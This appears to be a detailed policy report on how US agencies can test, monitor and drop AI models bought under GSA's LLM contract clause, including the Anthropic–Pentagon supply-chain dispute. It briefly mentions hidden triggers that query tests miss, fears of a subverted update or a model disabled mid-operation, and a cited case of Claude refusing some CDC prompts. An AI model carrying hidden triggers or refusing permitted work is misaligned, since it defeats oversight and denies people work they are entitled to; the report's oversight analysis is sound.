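| Scope | Any AI capability | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | Products in which an LLM is a material feature and receives or produces government data |
| Documents for impact assessments | Existing documents on request, including information needed for the M-25-21 assessment | Documentation duties, with an exception for trade secrets | Documents and testing methods tied to the truthfulness and neutrality principles, on request |
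| Automated government testing | At any time, on the system as deployed, with tools from the contractor | Kept, without advance notice | Kept, as a right to assess "the LLM" |
| Access to successor models | Reasonable effort to provide 30 days' access for major versions and 15 for minor ones | Probably kept, since March and final versions both include it | Kept, according to Zava |
| Notice of changes | Within 7 days of identifying a harmful change; 30 days before some planned changes | Duty to report changes, which ACT wanted GSA to narrow | Within 7 days for material changes that do material harm |
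| Trade secrets | The contractor provides documents and the government keeps them confidential | Exception to the documentation duties | Broader definition of the contractor's own background material |
| Duties passed to subcontractors | The contractor answers for its service providers | Passed to companies according to their role | Passed to subcontractors that handle government data |

The government's right to test, the notice of harmful changes and the access to successor models all survived in some form. The link to impact assessments is less certain. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles in the executive order on neutral AI. These overlap with an impact assessment but don't replace it, so the benefits agency should name the assessment in its own contract and list the information it needs.

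According to Wiley, the final clause also requires the contractor to provide guidance, documentation and "technical capability" when compliance depends on how an LLM is configured and deployed. An agency could cite this duty to get an explanation of the assistant's settings, but a vendor could reply that the duty concerns compliance with the clause, not with M-25-21.

In March, GSA told contracting officers to use the clause for AI capabilities in general. The final clause is narrower, covering LLMs, chatbots, AI agents and similar products. An agency that buys a facial recognition system or a conventional statistical model for flagging fraud would probably get none of these rights under the clause, even though either system could seriously affect people.

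The final clause is somewhat clearer about LLM products than the June draft. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) pointed out that GSA had not defined "processed by" or "incidental", two terms that helped determine which contracts were covered. The final clause expressly includes document and productivity tools that use an LLM. The disability assistant is clearly covered because its only function is to summarize files with an LLM. There might be disagreement over whether a small summarizing feature in a case-management system is material.

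### Testing the assistant on the live system

The right to run government tests goes furthest toward giving agencies their own evidence. Under the March draft, the government could at any time run its own benchmarks on the product "as deployed and configured for government users", and the contractor had to supply tools to automate them. "Government" meant any body entitled to buy through GSA, so the benefits agency could have run the tests itself.

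A product's terms of service might forbid automated queries or benchmarking, even though the agency already has query access. According to Wiley, the final clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking a button. The agency could therefore run its test even if the standard terms prohibited it.

The agency could run its 500 closed claims, which senior examiners have already labeled, through the finished product, including the integrator's prompt, filters and search component. It wouldn't have to tell the vendor the test date. In the June draft, GSA kept the right to test unannounced and did not promise to disclose its benchmarks in advance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

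Submitting files automatically is easier than grading the summaries automatically. The agency could have a second model compare each summary with the examiners' list and flag possible omissions, but the second model would make mistakes too. Suppose it flags 90% of the summaries that really omit a finding and wrongly flags 2% of the complete ones. If the assistant's true omission rate is *p*, the share of summaries it flags, *q*, will be about:

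*q* = 0.90*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − 0.02) ÷ 0.88

If the second model flags 45 of the 500 summaries, or 9%, the estimated omission rate is about 8%. If it flags 15, or 3%, the estimate is about 1%, and most of the flags are false alarms. The agency needs examiners to grade some summaries by hand to find out how often the second model is wrong. It also needs to allow for sampling error in all the figures. Automation saves the most work when the agency repeats the test, because the agency can reuse the answer key and may need only a small new sample of hand-graded summaries.

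With this arrangement, the agency could repeat its checks every month and see whether results worsened after an update. If the assistant failed, the agency would have its own evidence to show the reseller, including every failed summary.

A change in wording could weaken the right to test. Will quotes the final clause as allowing automated assessments "of the LLM", whereas the March draft referred to the AI system as deployed. A vendor might argue that the agency can test the underlying model but not the finished assistant. Tests would then miss faults in the search component, such as skipping handwritten notes. The argument is far from certain to succeed, because the title of the June draft used "LLMs" as shorthand for "Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The agency could prevent the dispute by stating in its contract that the test covers the complete product.

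GSA listed bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" as subjects for testing, along with any other factors the government chooses. Omitted medical findings could be tested under truthfulness or as one of the other factors. The agency would still have to decide what counts as passing.

### What the test would leave hidden

Government-run tests also work by querying the model, so like other query tests, they would not reveal the training data or reliably detect hidden triggers. If the assistant omitted a specialist's report, the agency would see the omission but might not know whether the model had received the report.

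The March draft included a way to answer that last question. If a system used reasoning, document retrieval or AI agents, it had to provide a summary of the steps between input and output. The summary had to cover:

- what the system did and where it made decisions;
- which model it sent each request to, and why;
- how it retrieved information, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts.

The disability assistant's retrieval record could show which pages reached the model. If the specialist's report was in the claimant's file but not among those pages, the search component would probably be at fault. The routing record could show that the integrator had started sending short files to a cheaper model. Both records would come from the vendor's software, so the agency couldn't be sure they were complete, but it could compare them with the files and the summaries.

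This was one of the duties that software companies opposed because it might expose how their products work. Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention it. An agency that wants such records should ask for them in its own contract, since GSA's clause may not provide them.

Ownership of logs could also become a problem. In the March draft, GSA counted logs and metadata among the outputs that belong to the government, except for technical data, such as processing times, that revealed nothing about government use. According to Wiley, the final definition of outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information" and the contractor's proprietary data. A list of retrieved pages seems closer to a record of the agency's work than to a processing time, but a vendor might disagree. The final clause separately defines "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the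 government works.

The March draft of the contract classified benchmarks, test files and methods as government data and barred vendors from training models on such data. This gave agencies a legal reason to expect that their 500 claims would stay out of training. Querying the model can't prove that the vendor complied, so the agency should still hold back some labeled files.

### When the vendor changes the model

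A contract can also give an agency time to test a new model before having to rely on it. In its March draft, GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer access to the new model and its documentation, alongside the old model, for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one.

Zava distinguishes this kind of access from mere notice that a model is being retired. A buyer who knows the retirement date still can't judge the replacement without trying it. Zava recommends that private companies copy GSA's combination of notice, access to the successor and buyer-run tests, although most lack GSA's bargaining power.

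With both versions available, the benefits agency could run the same files through each. Suppose that in 5% of files the new model omitted a finding the old one had included, and in 1% it included a finding the old one had omitted. The agency would need about 290 files to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If an examiner took 15 minutes to grade each summary, the 580 summaries, two per file, would take 145 hours. One person working full-time could just about finish within 30 calendar days. A 15-day window would require two people, and the agency would have to prepare the files and the answer key in advance.

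A reseller that makes a "reasonable effort" may still be unable to offer a 30-day comparison, for example if the developer gives its own customers only two weeks' notice. The March draft also let an agency and a contractor revise the terms on model changes for a particular order, so an agency could demand longer access or a vendor could negotiate the access away.

The duty to report harmful changes is less useful for preventing errors, because the notice can arrive after the change. Under the March draft, the seven-day notice period began when the contractor identified the problem. An office that decides 50,000 claims a year handles about 960 in a week. If an update raised the omission rate from 2% to 6%, about 38 more summaries would omit a finding during those seven days, even if the vendor noticed the problem immediately.

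A vendor whose own tests don't include disability files might not notice that an update that improved its average scores also made the assistant worse at handling psychiatric evidence. The final clause, as Will quotes it, covers a "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance or truthfulness. The contractor is the first to judge whether a change fits that description. Regularly rerunning old claims would protect the agency better than waiting for the vendor's notice.

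The March draft required a contractor to disclose the AI systems it used within 30 days of winning the contract. The contractor also had to give 30 days' written notice before a planned material change to those systems, and 30 days' notice before adding a new service provider. Under these terms, the benefits agency would know in advance that the integrator planned to switch models, even if the integrator expected the new one to be better. Will's account of the final clause mentions only the seven-day duty, so an agency that wants advance notice of every model switch should write it into the contract.

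### When the reseller doesn't have the answer

A contract can require a contractor to disclose information about a model, but the contractor can comply only if it can get that information. In its comments on the June draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that most contractors only integrate or use other companies' models and can't compel the developers to disclose information about them. GSA tried different ways to get around this problem.

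GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for everyone behind the product. The June draft required contractors to pass the duties through the whole LLM supply chain, including to developers with no part in the main contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The final clause applies the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, saying that duties "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

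The result depends on where the model runs. If the developer hosts the model behind the disability assistant, it receives claimants' files, and the reseller must pass the clause on to it. If the integrator instead runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer never sees a claim and owes the agency nothing under the clause. The integrator then has many obligations to the agency but doesn't know what was in the training data. A cloud company that hosts another developer's model could be in the same position.

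This is a sensible way to protect claimants' records, since only companies that receive the records can leak them. It works less well for verifying a model, because the company that knows most about how the model was trained may never handle government data.

The final clause defines a "fully open model" as one whose architecture, weights, code, and training and test datasets are all open to public inspection. If the integrator used such a model, the agency could have experts examine the training data without anyone's permission. Examining billions of words would still be a large job, and the agency would have to check that the integrator hadn't trained the model further.

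When agencies can't get records, they may receive signed statements (attestations) instead. PilieroMazza, a law firm, explained that contractors could meet the June draft's due diligence requirement by either passing on the clause or getting attestations from third parties. The final clause also accepts subcontractors' attestations as part of the evidence of compliance. If a developer falsely attests that it never trained on the agency's files, the agency has somebody to hold responsible, but the attestation doesn't help the agency find out that the claim is false.

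The trade-secret exception could limit disclosure even when a developer has duties under the contract. GSA's March draft required the government to keep sensitive documents confidential. Crowell & Moring described the June exception as a protection for contractors, alongside a separate one for material they had developed before the contract. A developer may reasonably want to keep competitors from learning how it trained its model, and an agency can protect that interest by reading the records in confidence. If the developer withholds them altogether, the agency has to leave a gap in its impact assessment or choose another product.

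### Which purchases the clause covers

GSA's clause can also cover other agencies' purchases, because they buy through GSA's contracts. Alston & Bird, a law firm, wrote that GSA intended the clause for the Federal Supply Schedule (also called the Multiple Award Schedule), OASIS+ and its other government-wide contracts. GSA planned to add the final clause to the Schedule in a 6 November update. The benefits agency could get the clause by ordering the assistant through a GSA contract that includes it. In a contract the agency signed directly with the reseller, the clause would apply only if both agreed to it.

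The clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to seek a change. An agency that bought the assistant in 2025 may therefore have neither GSA's testing right nor the terms in M-25-22, even though it has had to follow the minimum practices since April 2026.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its published regulations before formally changing them. The deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. GSA had set no dates for the rulemaking when Will reported on the clause in October. The testing and notice terms could still change, and vendors that disliked them will have another chance to object when GSA takes public comments during the rulemaking.

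No equivalent clause appears to apply across the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most agencies' purchasing, is undergoing a major rewrite. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* lists Part 39, on information technology, among the parts open for comment. Terms on testing AI would fit naturally in Part 39, but the revision may not include them.

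Industry and legal experts were still urging the council that writes the FAR to set standards for AI at the end of October, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Their immediate concern was agencies' use of AI to evaluate bids, which no federal acquisition rule covered. That is a different problem from testing the AI an agency buys.

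For now, agencies that buy outside GSA's contracts have to turn OMB's memoranda into contract terms themselves. The benefits agency could borrow GSA's language on testing and successor models, add the March draft's terms on records and advance notice, and specify that it may test the complete assistant. It would need to do this before choosing a vendor, while the reseller is still competing for the sale.

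## Whether agencies can stop using a system that fails

Testing rights are of little use if a vendor loses nothing when its system fails. Suppose the benefits agency's contract allows omissions in at most 5% of summaries, and the agency tests the assistant on 500 closed claims and finds omissions in 8% of the summaries. The agency can stop using the assistant immediately, because buying software doesn't oblige it to use the software. The contract mostly determines whether the reseller must fix the fault for free, whether the agency still owes the subscription, and who pays to remove the system.

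### From a correction to termination for cause

The mildest remedy is a correction. Federal contracts for commercial products generally let an agency make the contractor redo faulty work at no extra charge. The benefits agency could send the reseller the 40 failed summaries and set a date for a retest on different files. A correction works best when the fault is in something the integrator controls, such as the search component. If the neglect of psychiatric evidence comes from the model itself, the reseller may have to wait for the developer's next version.

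The agency could also suspend the assistant until the vendor fixes it, and have examiners read whole files in the meantime. The contract should specify whether the agency keeps paying during a suspension, because a vendor that is still being paid has little reason to hurry.

Many federal contracts run for a year and give the agency options to extend them. An agency can let an option lapse without proving any fault, and it owes nothing for the years it doesn't buy. But if the assistant fails its test in the second month, the agency may have to wait ten more months to leave this way. The months before an option is due are also a good time to renegotiate. In M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to add its LLM terms to existing contracts, where practicable, before exercising an option. The benefits agency could ask for testing rights in the same negotiation.

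Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract early because it no longer wants the product, whether or not the vendor is at fault. The government pays for the work done so far and for reasonable costs that the termination causes.

Termination for cause, also called termination for default, is the harshest of these remedies. The government owes nothing for work it rightly rejected, can claim damages such as the extra cost of a replacement, and records the termination where other agencies will see it. If the contractor challenges the decision and the agency can't prove the failure, the termination usually becomes one for convenience, and the agency has to pay what it would owe for that kind of termination.

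The benefits agency would have a reasonable case with a 5% limit in the contract and all 500 summaries on file. If the contract promised only an "accurate" assistant, the reseller could argue that 92% is accurate, and the agency's lawyers would probably prefer to terminate for convenience.

### Why OMB wants terms labeled "material"

M-26-04 says agencies should identify its relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". OMB's reason is that this label supports termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label makes it harder for a contractor fighting a termination to argue that it broke only a minor term.

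The word also matters under the False Claims Act, although OMB doesn't mention the act. A company can be liable if it knowingly makes a false statement that is material to the government's decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and "material" means, roughly, that the falsehood could influence the payment.

Suppose the reseller's own tests show omissions in 8% of summaries, but it certifies that the assistant meets the 5% limit and sends monthly invoices. Each invoice could be a false claim, and the label would help the government show that the limit mattered. If the reseller honestly and carefully measured 4% but was wrong, the act probably wouldn't apply, though the agency could still terminate the contract.

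In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment doesn't automatically make it material. If the government knows that a contractor is violating a requirement and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement isn't material. The benefits agency would therefore damage its own case if it found the 8% rate and kept paying for a year without objecting, and on this point it would be worse off than an agency that had never run the test.

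OMB's recommendation also covers only the disclosures described in M-26-04, such as system cards and the results of bias tests. If the benefits agency wants the omission rate to count as material, it has to write the limit on that rate into the contract and label it material.

### Suspension and removal costs in GSA's clause

GSA's clause adds a right to suspend an LLM and makes contractors pay part of the cost of removing one that fails. GSA changed both terms considerably between the first draft and the final text. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* and LexBlog, which publishes lawyers' commentary, describe the March version. Will compares the June and final versions.

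| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | For "performance issues" or for breaking the unbiased AI principles | "Until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed" | "At any time" |
| Removal ("decommissioning") costs | Contractor pays "reasonable" costs after a termination for breaking the principles | Apparently capped | Contractor pays after a termination for cause, up to 25% of the affected order |
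| Neutrality | Contractor must follow the unbiased AI principles | Principles kept | Principles mostly removed; "reasonable efforts" toward factual accuracy |

The last right, to suspend use, is the broadest of the three because it doesn't depend on a fault. The benefits agency could suspend the assistant after one alarming result, then spend a week checking whether the result was real. Will's account includes no rule on payment during a suspension, so an agency should add one to its order.

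Crowell & Moring listed a cap on removal costs in its June summary. It also listed written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a termination for cause, which would have addressed contractors' complaint that they might learn of a failed test only when the government moved to terminate.

Under the final cap, the contractor pays the cost of removing a system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. Suppose the benefits agency has a $2 million order for the assistant, and retrieving the agency's data, disconnecting the assistant from the case-management software and restoring the old process would cost $800,000. The reseller would pay $500,000 and the agency would pay the remaining $300,000.

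A small reseller can plan for a cost of that size, which makes it more likely to bid. But the cap leaves the agency least protected when the product is cheap and deeply embedded in its work. If the clause applied to a $1 order, the contractor would owe at most 25 cents.

### Dollar deals and the cost of leaving

In August and September 2025, GSA announced government-wide deals at about that price for ChatGPT Enterprise ($1 per agency for a year), Claude ($1 per agency), and Google's Gemini for Government (47 cents per agency through 2026). It also made the 18-month deal for Grok at 42 cents.

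At these prices, agencies can't put pressure on vendors by withholding payment. The vendors presumably want federal employees to get used to their products before the price goes up, so the government has leverage mostly at renewal. But by then, agencies may have built the product into their daily work.

The benefits agency would mainly need more labor if it stopped using the assistant. If the assistant saves an examiner an hour on each of about 960 claims a week, switching it off adds enough work for 24 full-time examiners. An agency that has already cut staff because of the assistant can't easily find 24 people, and a head of disability claims facing the resulting backlog will be tempted to call an 8% omission rate tolerable.

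Replacing only the model is much cheaper, because the integrator could keep the rest of the product and connect it to another developer's model. The agency would still have to grade new summaries for its 500 claims, which would take 125 hours at 15 minutes each. Substitutes for general-purpose models are fairly plentiful, since the discount deals alone covered four competing developers. But there may be only one or two finished products that can read the agency's forms and work with its case-management software. An agency would be in a stronger position if it required, at purchase, a product that can run on more than one model.

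How much a developer needs federal customers is harder to establish. Anthropic's direct agreement with the Defense Department was worth up to $200 million over two years. When the government tried to cut the company off in 2026, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue that year by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Most of that loss would have to come from defense contractors and other customers, since the defense agreement averaged at most $100 million a year. A single benefits agency's decision not to renew would affect a developer far less, although it could matter a great deal to a small reseller.

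### The break with Anthropic

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's usage policy barred military users from mass surveillance of Americans and from lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

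Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

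Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. In early March the department formally excluded Anthropic under two laws.

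Agencies reacted quickly. GSA suspended Claude on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic, and Homeland Security leaders called for firewall blocks. The Defense Department gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic wanted to constrain the military beyond what the law requires, and that it could alter Claude's behavior or disable it during operations. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. In court, the government cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

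The department later put less weight on the risk of a shutdown during an operation and argued mainly that Anthropic might deliver a subverted update. Some outsiders agreed that Anthropic was asking for too much control. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

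Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law wasn't written with AI in mind. It said it couldn't see the military's prompts, and couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

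### Two courts and two answers

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused a procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

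The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the exclusion under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it refused to pause the exclusion, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

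The 2018 law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the judges said the department couldn't be expected to keep using old versions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion but not a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

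The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

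At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could exclude Claude under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from the President's order at most of the civilian agencies in the case, but those agencies could still drop Claude by lawful means. The administration was divided. In September, a top Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). In the spring, according to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

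### What the dispute shows about stopping a vendor

The cut-off shows that agencies can stop using a general-purpose model within days if their leaders want to. Veterans Affairs suspended its government version of Claude four days after the President's order. The department had been warned in January about the risk its chat tools posed to patients, and its target date for new safeguards is April 2027. Suspending one product is easier than writing rules for several, but the difference in speed also reflects how much the department's leaders cared about each problem.

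Agencies can stop using a model that fast partly because they have others to switch to. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. One of Anthropic's business partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Switching was slower where Claude was part of a larger system, and trade associations told the court that some contractors would have to re-engineer their products.

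Even so, the government didn't get the term it wanted from Anthropic, which risked losing billions of dollars rather than give up two restrictions. A vendor would probably be much more willing to lower an omission rate, since fixing an assistant doesn't conflict with its principles. But an ordinary agency can't make the threat Hegseth made. The benefits agency can end its own contract and leave a bad record for other buyers to see. It can't order unrelated companies to stop dealing with the reseller, and Lin held that Hegseth couldn't give such an order either.

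The dispute shows little about what happens when a product fails a test, because Claude hadn't failed one. Anthropic said its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities". An agency that had 40 bad summaries and a written limit on them could end its contract without using a national security law.

The government's remaining argument does raise a verification problem. If Anthropic could hide a change in a new version, the department's tests might miss it, just as the benefits agency's tests could miss a hidden trigger. That worry is technically sound, but it applies to every developer whose models the government can't fully inspect. Lin observed that the Pentagon never explained in its record why testing each version before deployment would be inadequate. Better tests might have narrowed the disagreement,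 but they couldn't have settled who decides which uses are acceptable.

The dispute could also make vendors less candid. Anthropic's two restrictions were partly warnings about what Claude couldn't do reliably, and agencies need such warnings about high-impact uses. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. GSA's March draft would have added to the pressure by prohibiting contractors from using their own discretionary policies as grounds for refusing to produce outputs, according to LexBlog. If the disability assistant's developer knew that its model handled psychiatric records badly, the benefits agency would want the developer to say so and, if necessary, decline the work.

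### Political uses of the same powers

The government could also use its power to drop a vendor for a bad product to drop one for its politics. Critics of the July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" fear that the order's unbiased AI principles make this easy. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Neither the order nor OMB's memorandum defines "ideological", but an agency can terminate a vendor's contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

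In its defense, the administration says it is setting specifications for products it buys. OMB describes the aim as reliable outputs "free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas", and the memorandum doesn't regulate AI use outside government. The principles also require models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty, which any buyer would want. OMB reserves contract termination for vendors that refuse to fix a problem an agency has identified.

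This defense is strongest on truthfulness, since a Democratic and a Republican official who checked a summary against a medical record would find the same number of errors. It is weaker on neutrality, which has no agreed test.

The Anthropic dispute makes the fear more concrete, although the government didn't rely on the principles there. President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in the post ordering agencies to drop it. Lin treated such language as evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit, reviewing the exclusion under the 2018 law, found that the company's advocacy hadn't caused it. Even if the D.C. Circuit was right, a vendor might struggle to prove a political motive when the contract gives officials broad discretion.

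GSA's final clause reduced one part of that risk by removing most of the principles, but increased another by letting the government suspend a model without giving a performance reason. That discretion would help the benefits agency stop a dangerous assistant quickly, but it would help an official who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election just as much. OMB still requires agencies to put the principles into new LLM contracts, so removing them from GSA's clause doesn't free vendors from them.

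A pass mark in the contract would limit that discretion, because both the reseller and a judge could check the agency's count. But GSA's clause doesn't require a pass mark, and an official who wants to keep that discretion has no reason to add one.
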